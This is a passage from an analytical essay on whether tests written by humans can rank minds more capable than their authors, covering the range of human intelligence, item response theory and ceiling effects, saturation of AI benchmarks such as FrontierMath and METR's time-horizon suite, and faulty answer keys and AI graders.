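Early commenters on Yudkowsky's proposal also complained that the figure seems to reflect mainly the size of the problem. In a chess position with 32 legal moves, the best move is worth 5 bits whether a grandmaster or a beginner finds it. Another complaint was that the formula ignores the number of attempts. A program that tries a million combinations at random and keeps the best will typically be credited with about 20 bits, with no intelligence involved. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization",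 not as bits in an arbitrary domain, and added that nobody could calculate the exact figure for most real problems.

Measuring in bits gives the line a unit, but a worse problem for test authors is that they can't count the bits without knowing which outcomes are at least as good as the one the taker achieved. If the outcomes are answers to a difficult question, marking the test requires knowing which answers are better, and the sceptic says the authors lack that knowledge.

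### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky and Hofstadter disagree partly about what to measure. In a comment that Yudkowsky's reply attributes to her, Anna Salamon distinguished the effort needed to design a mind from what that mind can accomplish. She wrote that the distance from chimp to human is obviously far larger than the distance between humans in design effort, because the genetic differences took so much longer to evolve. This is less obvious for accomplishments, especially if one compares linear rather than logarithmic differences in technological innovation.

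Yudkowsky accepted that these are different scales but doubted they would diverge much. He warned that a sufficiently biased scale, such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity, can make the gap between Einstein and the idiot arbitrarily large. He also wanted to measure whatever produces accomplishments rather than accomplishments themselves, because accomplishments depend on circumstances. If someone locked one of two identical Einsteins in an asylum, the other would look far more intelligent to a historian.

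In his main thought experiment, a virus kills enough people with high IQs to move the whole bell curve down by one standard deviation. He argued that the next generation would still have physicists, some of whom would have managed a McDonald's in the old world. They would have grown up thinking of themselves as bright, and universities would have trained them accordingly.

This is a good argument that specialisation exaggerates the differences between people, but it doesn't show how good the new physicists would be. Suppose some discovery needs a person four standard deviations above the old average. About 1 person in 31,600 is at that level before the virus and 1 in 3.5 million after it. The new world would still have physics departments, but with about 110 times fewer people who could make such a discovery, relativity might take much longer to discover.

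*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research project that studies the pace of AI development, is the best collection of evidence for a wide range. It cites a 1957 finding by Shockley, one of the physicists Terman had turned away, that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The researchers and students had already chosen their fields, so the range in the whole population is presumably wider.

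But a tenfold gap in output need not mean a tenfold gap in ability. If a piece of research has eight steps that must all succeed, a scientist who is a third more likely to succeed at each step will finish about ten times as many pieces, because $(4/3)^8 \approx 10$. AI Impacts acknowledges that learning or qualities other than intelligence may explain part of such differences.

AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* sets out the opposite side's argument that all human brains have basically the same design, so the range of human intelligence must be narrow, and AI will probably cross it "in a blink". It then rejects this reasoning.

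People with similar brains can differ widely in intelligence, mainly because it is easy to make a machine worse by breaking a random part. Harmful mutations enter the human genome in every generation, and if they affect the mind, people will differ in intelligence however hard it is to build a better brain. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain may have much the same architecture as a healthy person's. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. We can therefore infer little about how differently two designs perform from how similar they are. AI Impacts likewise concludes that its evidence of large differences between people reveals little about how hard it is to improve on them.

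Alexander went further than either side and considered a human range much wider than the gap between humans and animals. He imagined a "Zoological IQ" of 10 for mice, 20 for chimps, 50 for the village idiot, 100 for an average person and 200 for Einstein. A project that took five years to reach the chimp's level at a steady rate would then need another 45 to reach Einstein's. He found some weak support in brain size. In a sample of 46 men, volumes ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and he judged that spread to be about the same as the gap between the smallest of these brains and a chimp's, which is 275 to 500. The spread is somewhat smaller, at 450 against a gap of at least 550. It is also hard to see why an extra cubic centimetre of brain should add the same amount of intelligence in both species.

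The gap between the village idiot and Einstein also depends on the task. A commenter on Overcoming Bias noted that mice, chimps and humans are fairly close in recognising objects and finding their way around. In language, Einstein and an average person are close, with the chimp well behind. In theoretical physics, Einstein is far ahead, and the average person is close to the chimp and the mouse.

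### How long machines took to cross it

Machines offer a more direct check, since people can watch them pass through the human range on particular tasks. These are the cases that AI Impacts collected:

| Task | Stretch covered | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | From an Elo rating of 1300 to 2800, the level of a world champion | About 40 years |
| Checkers | From challenging a respectable amateur (1952) to beating the second highest rated player ever (1994) | About 40 years |
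| Go | Most of the range from beginner to professional, by 2013 | About 25 years |
| *Jeopardy!* (a television quiz) | From the lower champions to beating Ken Jennings (2011) | 2 or 3 years |

AI Impacts guessed that programs would take at least a decade to cross the whole human range at *Jeopardy!*, since they had started among the champions. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) used the chess record to answer people who expect AI to go from normal human ability to Einstein's very quickly. Chess programs spent about four decades beating increasingly good players before one beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion.

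Progress in computer Go looks sudden or gradual depending on the starting date. According to Alexander, a program won a prize in 1997 for beating an 11-year-old who gave it a large head start. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AI systems also improved quickly at mathematics contests, going from the level of a selective American round to a reported perfect Olympiad score between 2024 and 2026, although that range of ability covers only the top human levels.

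These times are strong evidence against the prediction that AI must cross the human range almost instantly. They are weaker evidence about the drawing, because calendar time is yet another unit. Suppose the computing power behind chess programs doubled every two years, growing about a million times over 40 years. On a logarithmic axis of computing power, the programs would have moved through the human range at a constant speed, but on a linear axis they would have covered half the distance in the last two years. Elo ratings are also logarithmic, which partly explains the steady climb in the chess record.

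AI Impacts also concedes that most of its examples are board games, where people's skill differs partly because some have practised for decades. Self-driving cars may be a fairer case, since most adults learn to drive. In 2017, Alexander had the impression that these cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers.

Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He added that this took less than 7 percent of the field's 75-year history, or about five years. Whether that seems very long or short depends on whether one had expected days or another 40 years. He made clear that he was conceding a point about time and had not been talking about how much room there is above Einstein.

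### What a chimp could find out

"A chimp couldn't tell the difference between Einstein and the village idiot," Yudkowsky wrote, and he suspected that our descendants might not see much of a difference either. This is weak evidence that the two men are close in intelligence, because the failure may come from the chimp's own limits, just as a colour-blind person may be unable to tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one. The remark is more interesting as an argument about test authors. If chimps cannot rank two humans, perhaps humans cannot rank two minds as far above us as we are above chimps.

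The essay reports no experiment, but suppose chimps could set the two men a test. They would have to use tasks whose results a chimp can recognise, such as getting a nut out of a box. If the box is easy to open, both men get the nut and the chimps see no difference, but if it is so complicated that only Einstein can open it, the chimps can see that only he gets the nut. So a chimp can tell the two men apart whenever they differ on something it can observe and understand. But a chimp would need luck to come up with such a box, and it could never think of asking about gravity.

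A chimp might also rank the village idiot above Einstein. If the village idiot has stronger hands and more patience with boxes, he would win most of the chimps' tests, and the chimps couldn't tell from the results that they had missed the most important difference. Human test authors might likewise find a clear, repeatable difference between two superintelligences that has little to do with which is more intelligent.

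As with Vinge's dog, the comparison is arguably unfair to people, who have language, proof and written rules. People can write down the rules of a game and see who wins, even if they cannot follow the strategy. They can also write a proof in small steps, so that a reader can check each step without being able to find the next one. One commenter on Overcoming Bias thought the human brain "almost certainly Turing-complete", meaning that with enough time and memory it could carry out any computation that a computer can. A chimp could not do this even with a pencil. On this view, humans have crossed a threshold that lets them follow any single step of a greater mind's work, however far beyond them that mind is.

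The opposing argument begins with how long "enough time" could be. A person who checks one step per second needs 32 million years for a proof of $10^{15}$ steps. A computer could check the proof, but people would still have to understand the statement it proved, and a person can follow every step of an argument without seeing why anyone would want its conclusion. Someone also has to write the rules of a game. If people choose the game, winning it may reveal as little about the larger difference between two minds as opening a box reveals about someone's knowledge of physics. A chimp presumably doesn't notice that it lacks algebra, and humans could lack something just as basic and would have the same difficulty noticing it.

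The favourable answer seems right for any task where people can say in advance what counts as success. Humans have far more such tasks than chimps do, and some are hard enough to distinguish between minds well above those of the test's authors. The chimp comparison is more convincing when test authors have to decide which of two minds understands more in general. Hofstadter and Yudkowsky could both talk, read and follow a proof, yet they could not agree on how far apart two human beings are.

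## The ceiling: what a test can still tell apart

Human test authors, like the chimps with their nut box, learn nothing about two takers from an item that is much too easy or much too hard for both. Psychologists can calculate how quickly an item becomes less useful as its difficulty moves away from a taker's level. This calculation bears on the first two premises of the sceptical argument: that a test ranks two takers only through items on which they perform differently, and that two minds far above the authors differ only on items that are very hard for humans.

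### How much an item reveals

The calculation comes from item response theory, a statistical framework that psychologists first developed for educational tests. It puts takers and items on the same scale. If a taker has ability $\theta$ and an item has difficulty $b$, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

A test taker has a 50 percent chance of solving an item when their ability equals its difficulty. The item's discrimination, $a$, determines how sharply the chance changes around that point. If $a$ is 1.5 and ability and difficulty are measured in standard deviations, a taker one standard deviation above the item's difficulty solves it 82 percent of the time, and a taker two above it 95 percent.

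Each item then carries a certain amount of information about the taker:

$$I = a^2 P(1 - P)$$

The standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimated ability, is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the items. The product $P(1-P)$ is highest, at 0.25, when the taker has an even chance of answering correctly, and it approaches zero when success or failure is nearly certain.

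Suppose the authors write 40 items, each with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty three standard deviations above the human average, or IQ 145.

| Taker's ability | On the IQ scale | Chance of solving an item | Expected mistakes in 40 items | Standard error in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 145 | 50% | 20 | 3 |
| 4 | 160 | 82% | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 190 | 98.9% | 0.4 | 15 |
| 8 | 220 | 99.94% | 0.02 | 67 |
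| 10 | 250 | 99.997% | 0.001 | 300 |

The two highest IQs are positions on the ability scale rather than ranks, because ranking everyone alive would only give scores up to about 195. On the ability scale, each additional 15 points multiplies a taker's odds of solving one of these items by about 4.5. Item response theory therefore provides the kind of unit that Yudkowsky's line lacked, if the formula still holds at such high scores.

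Precision collapses because scores vary only when takers make mistakes. A taker at 220 makes about one mistake in 45 sittings of the whole test, and a taker at 250 makes about one in 900, so both nearly always get a perfect score. A perfect score is good evidence of an ability above about 170, since a taker at 170 has only a 5 percent chance of getting one, but it sets no upper limit. The error of 300 points should be read only as a sign that the test provides practically no information about how far above the ceiling such a taker is.

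Adding more items of the same difficulty barely reduces the error, because the taker will almost certainly solve each one. Bringing the error back down to 4 points would take about 550 items for the taker at 190, 11,000 for the one at 220 and 217,000 for the one at 250. Forty items would be enough if their difficulty were one standard deviation below the taker's level. Doubling the items' discrimination to 3 cuts the error at 145 from about 3 points to 1.6, but raises it at 190 from 15 to 71.

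Authors can also vary the difficulty of the items. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that items of one difficulty measure well only in a narrow range, and that spreading the difficulties out covers more levels but adds noise at each. With the 40 items spaced evenly between 3 and 10 standard deviations above average, the error would be about 5 points in the middle of that range and 7 at its ends. This would be a good test for all the takers in the table except the first two, who would find most of it impossible, but someone would have to write items for a level 10 standard deviations above average.

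Even 217,000 easy items would probably not work in practice, because the formula assumes that an able enough taker almost never fails. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by the AI testing organisation METR, mentions research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. A taker at 220 fails 1 in 1,800 of our items through lack of ability. If they also slip on 1 item in 200, nine out of ten of their mistakes are slips, and a taker at 205 who never slipped would score higher.

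Premise 2 is strictly false, because two minds far more intelligent than the test's authors still differ slightly in how often they fail easy items. But detecting such a small difference would take an impractical number of items, and careless mistakes would hide it anyway. The premise is therefore close enough to true for anyone who has only the scores.

### How quickly AI systems reached the top

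AI benchmarks have repeatedly run into this ceiling. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define a benchmark as saturated when the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level observed. For each of 60 text benchmarks they took the gap between the best score and the fifth best, and divided it by the standard error of that gap. With $R$ for the result, their saturation index is

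$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. The paper found 29 benchmarks with an index of at least 0.7, which it calls high, and 14 of these had an index of at least 0.9.

The figure of 29 is uncertain because it depends on how one calculates the noise. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. For a benchmark of 1,000 items on which the best system scores 95 percent and the fifth best 92, their method uses about 32 items and gives an index of 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With all 1,000 items, the index would be below 0.001, in the lowest category. When they tried the full item counts, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order hardly changed.

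The index also measures only how tightly the top systems cluster. A benchmark on which the top five systems all score 20 percent would count as saturated too, although Akhtar and colleagues would call that stagnation, since a better system could still pull ahead. The finding that larger benchmarks were less saturated follows partly from the formula, in which more items mean less noise.

Forty-three percent of the benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

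A cruder criterion gives a similar result. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, found that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had scored at least 80 percent on 27 of 52 benchmarks. All but two of the other 25 dated from 2024 or 2025, so the benchmarks that still left room at the top were mostly the newest.

Very difficult items delay saturation, but perhaps not for long. The research organisation Epoch AI built the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark from 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*). When the tier launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of them. The record rose to 13 percent with GPT-5 Pro, 31 with GPT-5.2 Pro (Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*) and 38 with GPT-5.4 Pro (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, 14 months after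 the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to the technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The model later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The first and last scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in between.

Leaked questions don't seem to explain the rise, at least up to GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 problems in use before the correction, but GPT-5.2 Pro solved only 5 of those 28, compared with 10 of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen.

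If the problems had all been equally difficult, each would have carried ten times as much information about a system that solves 38 percent of them as about one that solves 97.6 percent, and about five times as much as about one that solves 5 percent. Such a test works best during the few months when the top systems score near the middle, and even then its small number of problems limits it. GPT-5 Pro set its record of 13 percent by solving one more problem than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and the difference was not statistically significant.

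Scores on Epoch AI's next mathematics benchmark start near zero again. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3 percent. Two systems that solve none of the problems are as hard to tell apart as two that solve them all. But as systems improve, this benchmark will become more informative, while the older one can only become less so.

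### METR runs out of long tasks

METR measures difficulty in human working time. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that an AI system completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, the organisation fits a curve of success against task length for each system:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

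This is the item response theory formula, with the logarithm of the human time $t$ as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon $h$ as the ability, except that each system, rather than each task, has its own steepness $\beta$.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much items at the right level can reduce the uncertainty of an estimate. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Its time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 changed little, from 289 minutes to 320, but the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 1,268 minutes to 729, or from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

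The improvement didn't last. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. METR now marks all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The top of the interval is about 6.5 times the bottom. METR estimates that horizons had been doubling every 89 days since 2024, so the interval spans about eight months of progress.

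Short tasks are of little use here. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, another LessWrong post, remarks that Claude Opus 4.6's 98 percent success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes adds almost no information. METR's own analysis suggests that such tasks can even make the estimate worse. When the analyst changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the results had improved.

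A capable system occasionally fails a trivial task. A steep curve of success rate against task length would make such failures nearly impossible, so the fitted curve is shallower and drops to 50 percent at a longer task length. Results from many tasks of 20 or 40 hours would correct this, but there are few such tasks, so a couple of slips on five-minute tasks help determine how well the system is predicted to do on work that takes days.

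Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 35 percent. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because of a few tasks on which it did very well. METR concludes that the selection of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, and the LessWrong post calls for METR to add ones of 16 hours to five days. It argues that METR has the money and questions why this hasn't happened. Part of the reason may be that people have to be able to do the tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. By its own analysis, 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, so a task listed at 16 hours could easily take 5. To measure a 40-hour task properly, METR would have to pay several experts for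 a week each, and some of them would fail.

The newsletter Understanding AI describes a deeper obstacle. Benchmarks use self-contained tasks with a clear result, whereas a real project of several weeks involves other people and changing goals, and its participants may not agree at the end whether it went well. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents an economic model which assumes that each further step in difficulty costs more than the last, but the paper doesn't measure this. METR's experience fits the assumption, but tasks that take people weeks may be expensive for reasons that don't apply to, say, hard mathematics.

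### Linking tests into one scale

The talent searches avoided a ceiling by giving 12-year-olds a test made for 17-year-olds. AI researchers do something similar with a series of benchmarks, which they link through systems that were tested on more than one of them.

Suppose system X took only an easy benchmark and scored 50 percent, system Z took only a hard one and scored 73 percent, and system Y took both, scoring 88 percent on the easy one and 27 percent on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a discrimination of 1, the formula puts Y two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is three units above the easy one. X is level with the easy benchmark and Z is one unit above the hard one, so Z is four units above X, even though they have no test in common.

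Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 systems and 38 benchmarks at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the method to continuously updated data, and now covers 41 benchmarks. Its formula is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the system's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ the benchmark's slope. A whole benchmark takes the place of a single item. A computer finds the values of all three that best fit the scores, along with a range of uncertainty for each.

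The scale needs two fixed points, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers look like IQs but aren't based on how people rank, and any other pair would have worked as well.

The method assumes that one number can represent a system's capability. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case" and that they chose it for simplicity. It still predicts scores fairly well, explaining on average 71 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. The assumption is more doubtful when people are included. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI systems, so the two groups would not agree on which items are difficult. This is also a gap in premise 2, since such items can separate two AI systems without being hard for the test's authors. But no such items would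 exist for a mind that was better than people at everything.

The method also needs benchmarks that overlap in difficulty. If every system that took the easy benchmark scored 100 percent and every system that took the hard one scored 0, nobody could work out how far apart the two benchmarks are. Ho and colleagues mention that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0 percent on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty have to fill such gaps.

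Linking lets researchers compare systems over many years on an index with no maximum, but it does not raise the ceiling of the hardest benchmark in the series. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the ARC-AGI benchmark a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A system at 165 on the index would score 98.4 percent on that benchmark, and a system at 175 would score 99.8 percent. An easier benchmark would separate them even less, unless its slope were much shallower. Epoch AI therefore includes a system only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent, so a system scoring above 90 percent on every benchmark would get no index value.

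The series must always have benchmarks at the top that the best systems mostly fail, and their difficulty is the hardest to estimate. Ho and colleagues suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high. Most systems score near zero on these benchmarks, and a score near zero fits a benchmark that is slightly too hard about as well as one that is far too hard. Researchers can't tell how difficult such a benchmark is until some system begins to solve it.

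### Judging how a system solved an easy item

A test can produce written solutions as well as scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, from October 2026, examines whether the written record of a correct solution can show how well the solver would do on harder items. Similarly, a chess coach who watches two players each beat a beginner may be able to tell how they would do against stronger opponents.

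The researchers simulated saturation with past systems. They called an item easy if the three most capable systems of the previous half-year had all solved it, and set the harder items aside. For each new system, they used only the records from easy items it had solved correctly, so every system had, in effect, a perfect score. They then tested several methods of predicting, from these records alone, each system's ability on the harder items, which they had measured with item response theory.

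The best method used another AI system as a judge, which compared a new system's solutions with those of an older system whose ability was known, over many such pairs. Across 16 systems from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only scores. The researchers report this as a 5.3-fold improvement. The typical error fell from about 1.2 units to 0.5.

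The baseline was easy to beat, however, because it gave every new system the average ability of the older ones, even though newer AI systems would be expected to be better. A baseline that continued the existing trend would have been a fairer comparison. Still, the judge's errors did not grow as the new systems moved further beyond the best of the older ones, and a method for use above the ceiling needs that property. In coding, the judge also beat the baseline for all six commercial systems the researchers tried, even without access to the systems' reasoning.

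The method failed on reasoning models, a new kind of system that works through a problem at length before answering. These models arrived in early 2025 and were much better at mathematics than their predecessors. The judge underestimated five of them by 2.1 to 3 units. Removing the reasoning from the records only about halved the squared error, so the unfamiliar length of the text can't have been the whole problem. The relation between how a solution looks and its author's ability had also changed.

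Premise 2 has to allow for such differences on easy items, but a sceptic can reply that a mind far above the authors would be a much bigger change than reasoning models were. It might solve every easy item in one correct line, with no working to compare. The researchers also found the judge's mistake only because they could test the new systems on harder items with known answers. If the whole benchmark had been saturated, they would have had nothing to check the judge's low estimates against.

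## The answer key: when the taker knows better than the author

The fourth premise of the sceptical argument is that an author knows only answers within human reach. This is too generous to authors in one way, since they also believe wrong answers to questions they could have got right, and these mistakes can end up in the answer key. The premise may also be too strict, because an author who could never find an answer might still recognise it when a taker gives it.

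A test taker who knows better than the author can lose marks because the answer key is wrong, or because the question allows a better answer than the one in the key. Even when the key is sound, the grader may not be able to follow a correct answer.

### Wrong keys

Suppose a test has 100 items and its answer key is wrong on 10 of them. A taker who answers every item correctly scores 90, while a taker who makes the same 10 mistakes as the authors and no others scores 100. The test ranks the two in the wrong order, and repeating it would give the same result.

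Few takers share all of an author's mistakes, so a more general formula is useful:

$$\text{score} = (1-w)\,p + w\,m$$

Here $w$ is the share of items with a wrong key, $p$ is how often the taker is right on the other items, and $m$ is how often the taker gives the same wrong answer as the key. The table keeps $w$ at 10 percent and assumes the stronger taker never makes the author's mistakes.

| Right on the sound items (stronger and weaker taker) | Weaker taker makes the author's mistakes | Stronger taker's score | Weaker taker's score |
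|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 40% | Half the time | 63 | 41 |
| 99% and 95% | Half the time | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| 99% and 95% | Never | 89.1 | 85.5 |

Faulty items don't matter much among takers of middling ability, who differ enough in ability to be ranked correctly anyway, but near the top of the test they can reverse the order of the takers. The effect also depends on the kind of mistake the author made. Hardly anyone will reproduce a typing error, so every taker loses about the same share of marks. But if the author fell for a tempting mistake, weaker takers get marks for falling for it too.

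Test makers can often find items with a faulty answer key by looking for ones where the highest scorers are marked wrong and the others are marked right. This requires a group of takers who know the right answer, and there may be no such group for the hardest items.

Faulty items also make up a larger share of takers' failures as the takers improve. Suppose 5 items in 100 have a wrong key that nobody matches. A system that solves half of the other 95 fails about 52 items, including the 5 faulty ones. A system that solves 98 percent of them fails about 7, including the same 5.

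Faulty items can be common even when expert mathematicians write and vet the problems, as they did for FrontierMath, whose hardest tier has since been saturated by AI systems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and planned a thorough human review. It released a new version on 12 June, and the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 percent of the original 350. In the hardest tier, the errors affected 19 of the 50 problems.

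Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls these errors "small but critical". Even a small error can matter because a system submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and gets one point or none. If all 19 errors in the hardest tier made the keyed answer wrong, a system that solved every problem would have scored 62 percent on the original version. This figure is rough because some errors may have been in the wording. On the corrected tier, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent.

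Epoch AI reports that all systems' scores rose but their ranking stayed similar. The formula predicts this if almost no system reproduces an author's error, and a wrong answer to a FrontierMath problem is usually a number that nobody else would reach. A wrong key could do more harm on a multiple-choice test, where it is one of four or five options and some takers will choose it. The FrontierMath review is therefore only weak evidence that wrong keys reverse rankings, though it is strong evidence that experts write them.

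Some benchmarks select questions in a way that increases the share of wrong keys. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, includes only questions that leading AI systems had failed. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the AI systems solve 80 percent of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, which raises the share of wrong keys from 5 percent to 21 percent.

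FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025) reports published evidence that directly conflicted with about 29 percent of the keyed answers. The benchmark's makers later partly replicated the finding. A taker who knows the literature well could therefore lose marks for that knowledge, although a conflict with a published paper does not prove the key wrong, since the paper may be in error.

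Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, give an example that a reader can check. It comes from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 problems at the level of mathematical Olympiads. The problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers $m$ and $n$ for which $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The key lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 answered that there are infinitely many pairs, namely all the solutions of

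$$m^2 + n^2 = 5(mn - 1)$$

The pair (9, 2) shows that the key is incomplete, because $9 \times 2 - 1 = 17$ and $81 + 4 = 85 = 5 \times 17$. The benchmark includes a written argument that only the four pairs work. An AI grader told to treat the key as correct marked GPT-5 wrong, but it would have given the mark to a taker who had stopped at the same four pairs.

### Questions with a better answer than the key

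An item can also have a reasonable key and still penalise a good answer. Asked to continue the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, most people say 32, and a test's key would agree. But suppose someone marks $n$ points on a circle, joins every pair with a straight line and counts the regions inside. One point gives one region, and two, three, four and five points give 2, 4, 8 and 16. Six points give at most 31, according to the formula

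$$R(n) = 1 + \binom{n}{2} + \binom{n}{4}$$

A taker who answers 31 is therefore following a perfectly good rule. In fact, there is a rule for any next number $x$ at all. Counting from $n = 0$, the expression

$$2^n + (x - 32)\binom{n}{5}$$

produces 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then $x$.

The usual defence of the key is that the taker should find the simplest rule, and doubling is simpler than counting the regions of a cut-up circle. This works well for most short series. But how simple a rule seems depends on which ideas the taker already has, and nobody has shown that very different minds would agree on which rule is simplest for harder items.

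A mind far above the author would probably see both answers and recognize that the author wants 32. If it is trying to score well, it answers 32 and gets the same mark as a bright child. The item then doesn't misplace it on the scale, but doesn't show how able it is either. Harder items are more of a problem, because several rules may seem equally natural to the taker, and it has to guess which one a human thought of. An unusual mind could fail such an item because it knows too little about people. Khovanova's circle and triangle were a mild case of this between two humans.

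Authors can avoid the problem by stating what an answer must achieve instead of which answer they want. The mathematicians who run First Proof do this. Their project gives AI systems problems that researchers have solved in their own work but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten such problems, two of which show how much a good answer can differ from the one the researchers had found.

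One problem asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain coefficients, meaning a set of objects that the coefficients count. Three AI systems each gave a correct interpretation, different from the others and from the human solution. The referees thought one of them was simpler than the human solution but more contrived. A grader who accepted only the human answer would have marked all three wrong.

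The other problem was to find the values of $p$ for which a weighted sum of independent random events, each with probability $p$, has at least a probability $p$ of reaching $p$. The mathematicians who set the problem did not know the complete answer. They had proved that the inequality holds for every $p$ up to $10^{-46}$ and suspected that it holds up to 1/3. An AI system called ProofCouncil missed the idea behind their proof but proved the inequality for $p = 1/k$ for every whole number $k$ and for $p = 2/k$ from $k = 6$ upwards. The case of $2/k$ appears to be new. Because neither answer covers all the values in the other, the referees had to judge the solution on its merits. All three recommended accepting it after minor revisions.

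### Graders who cannot follow the answer

Grading without a simple key requires a grader who understands the answer. AI models often do this job on benchmarks that let takers answer freely. Such a judge reads the answer and decides whether it means the same as the key, which can be difficult even when the key is right. One Omni-MATH key was

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(n+1-i,\ 2i-1)$$

and GPT-5 answered $\lceil n(n+1)/3 \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. The two are equal. Two mathematicians confirmed it with the help of several AI systems, but Omni-Judge, the judge that the benchmark's makers had trained for the purpose, marked the answer wrong.

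Ballon and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. A mathematician read all the problem statements twice and edited 647. The researchers then set aside 247 problems that can't be graded fairly by comparing a response with a short answer, such as those that require a proof. Five AI systems answered the remaining 4,181 problems, and two judges marked the same answers.

| System | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
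|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Omni-Judge ranked Kimi K2 Thinking first, and GPT-5 mini ranked Gemini 3 Pro first. The judges differed more on harder problems. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between them grew from 3.3 percentage points on the easiest quarter of the problems to 12 on the hardest quarter.

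To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4 percent of the cases where neither the problem nor its key was faulty. The judges disagreed on only 8 percent of GPT-5's answers, so if the sample is representative, Omni-Judge misjudged roughly 7 percent of them all. It marked some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and these mistakes largely cancelled out in GPT-5's total but not in Gemini 3 Pro's.

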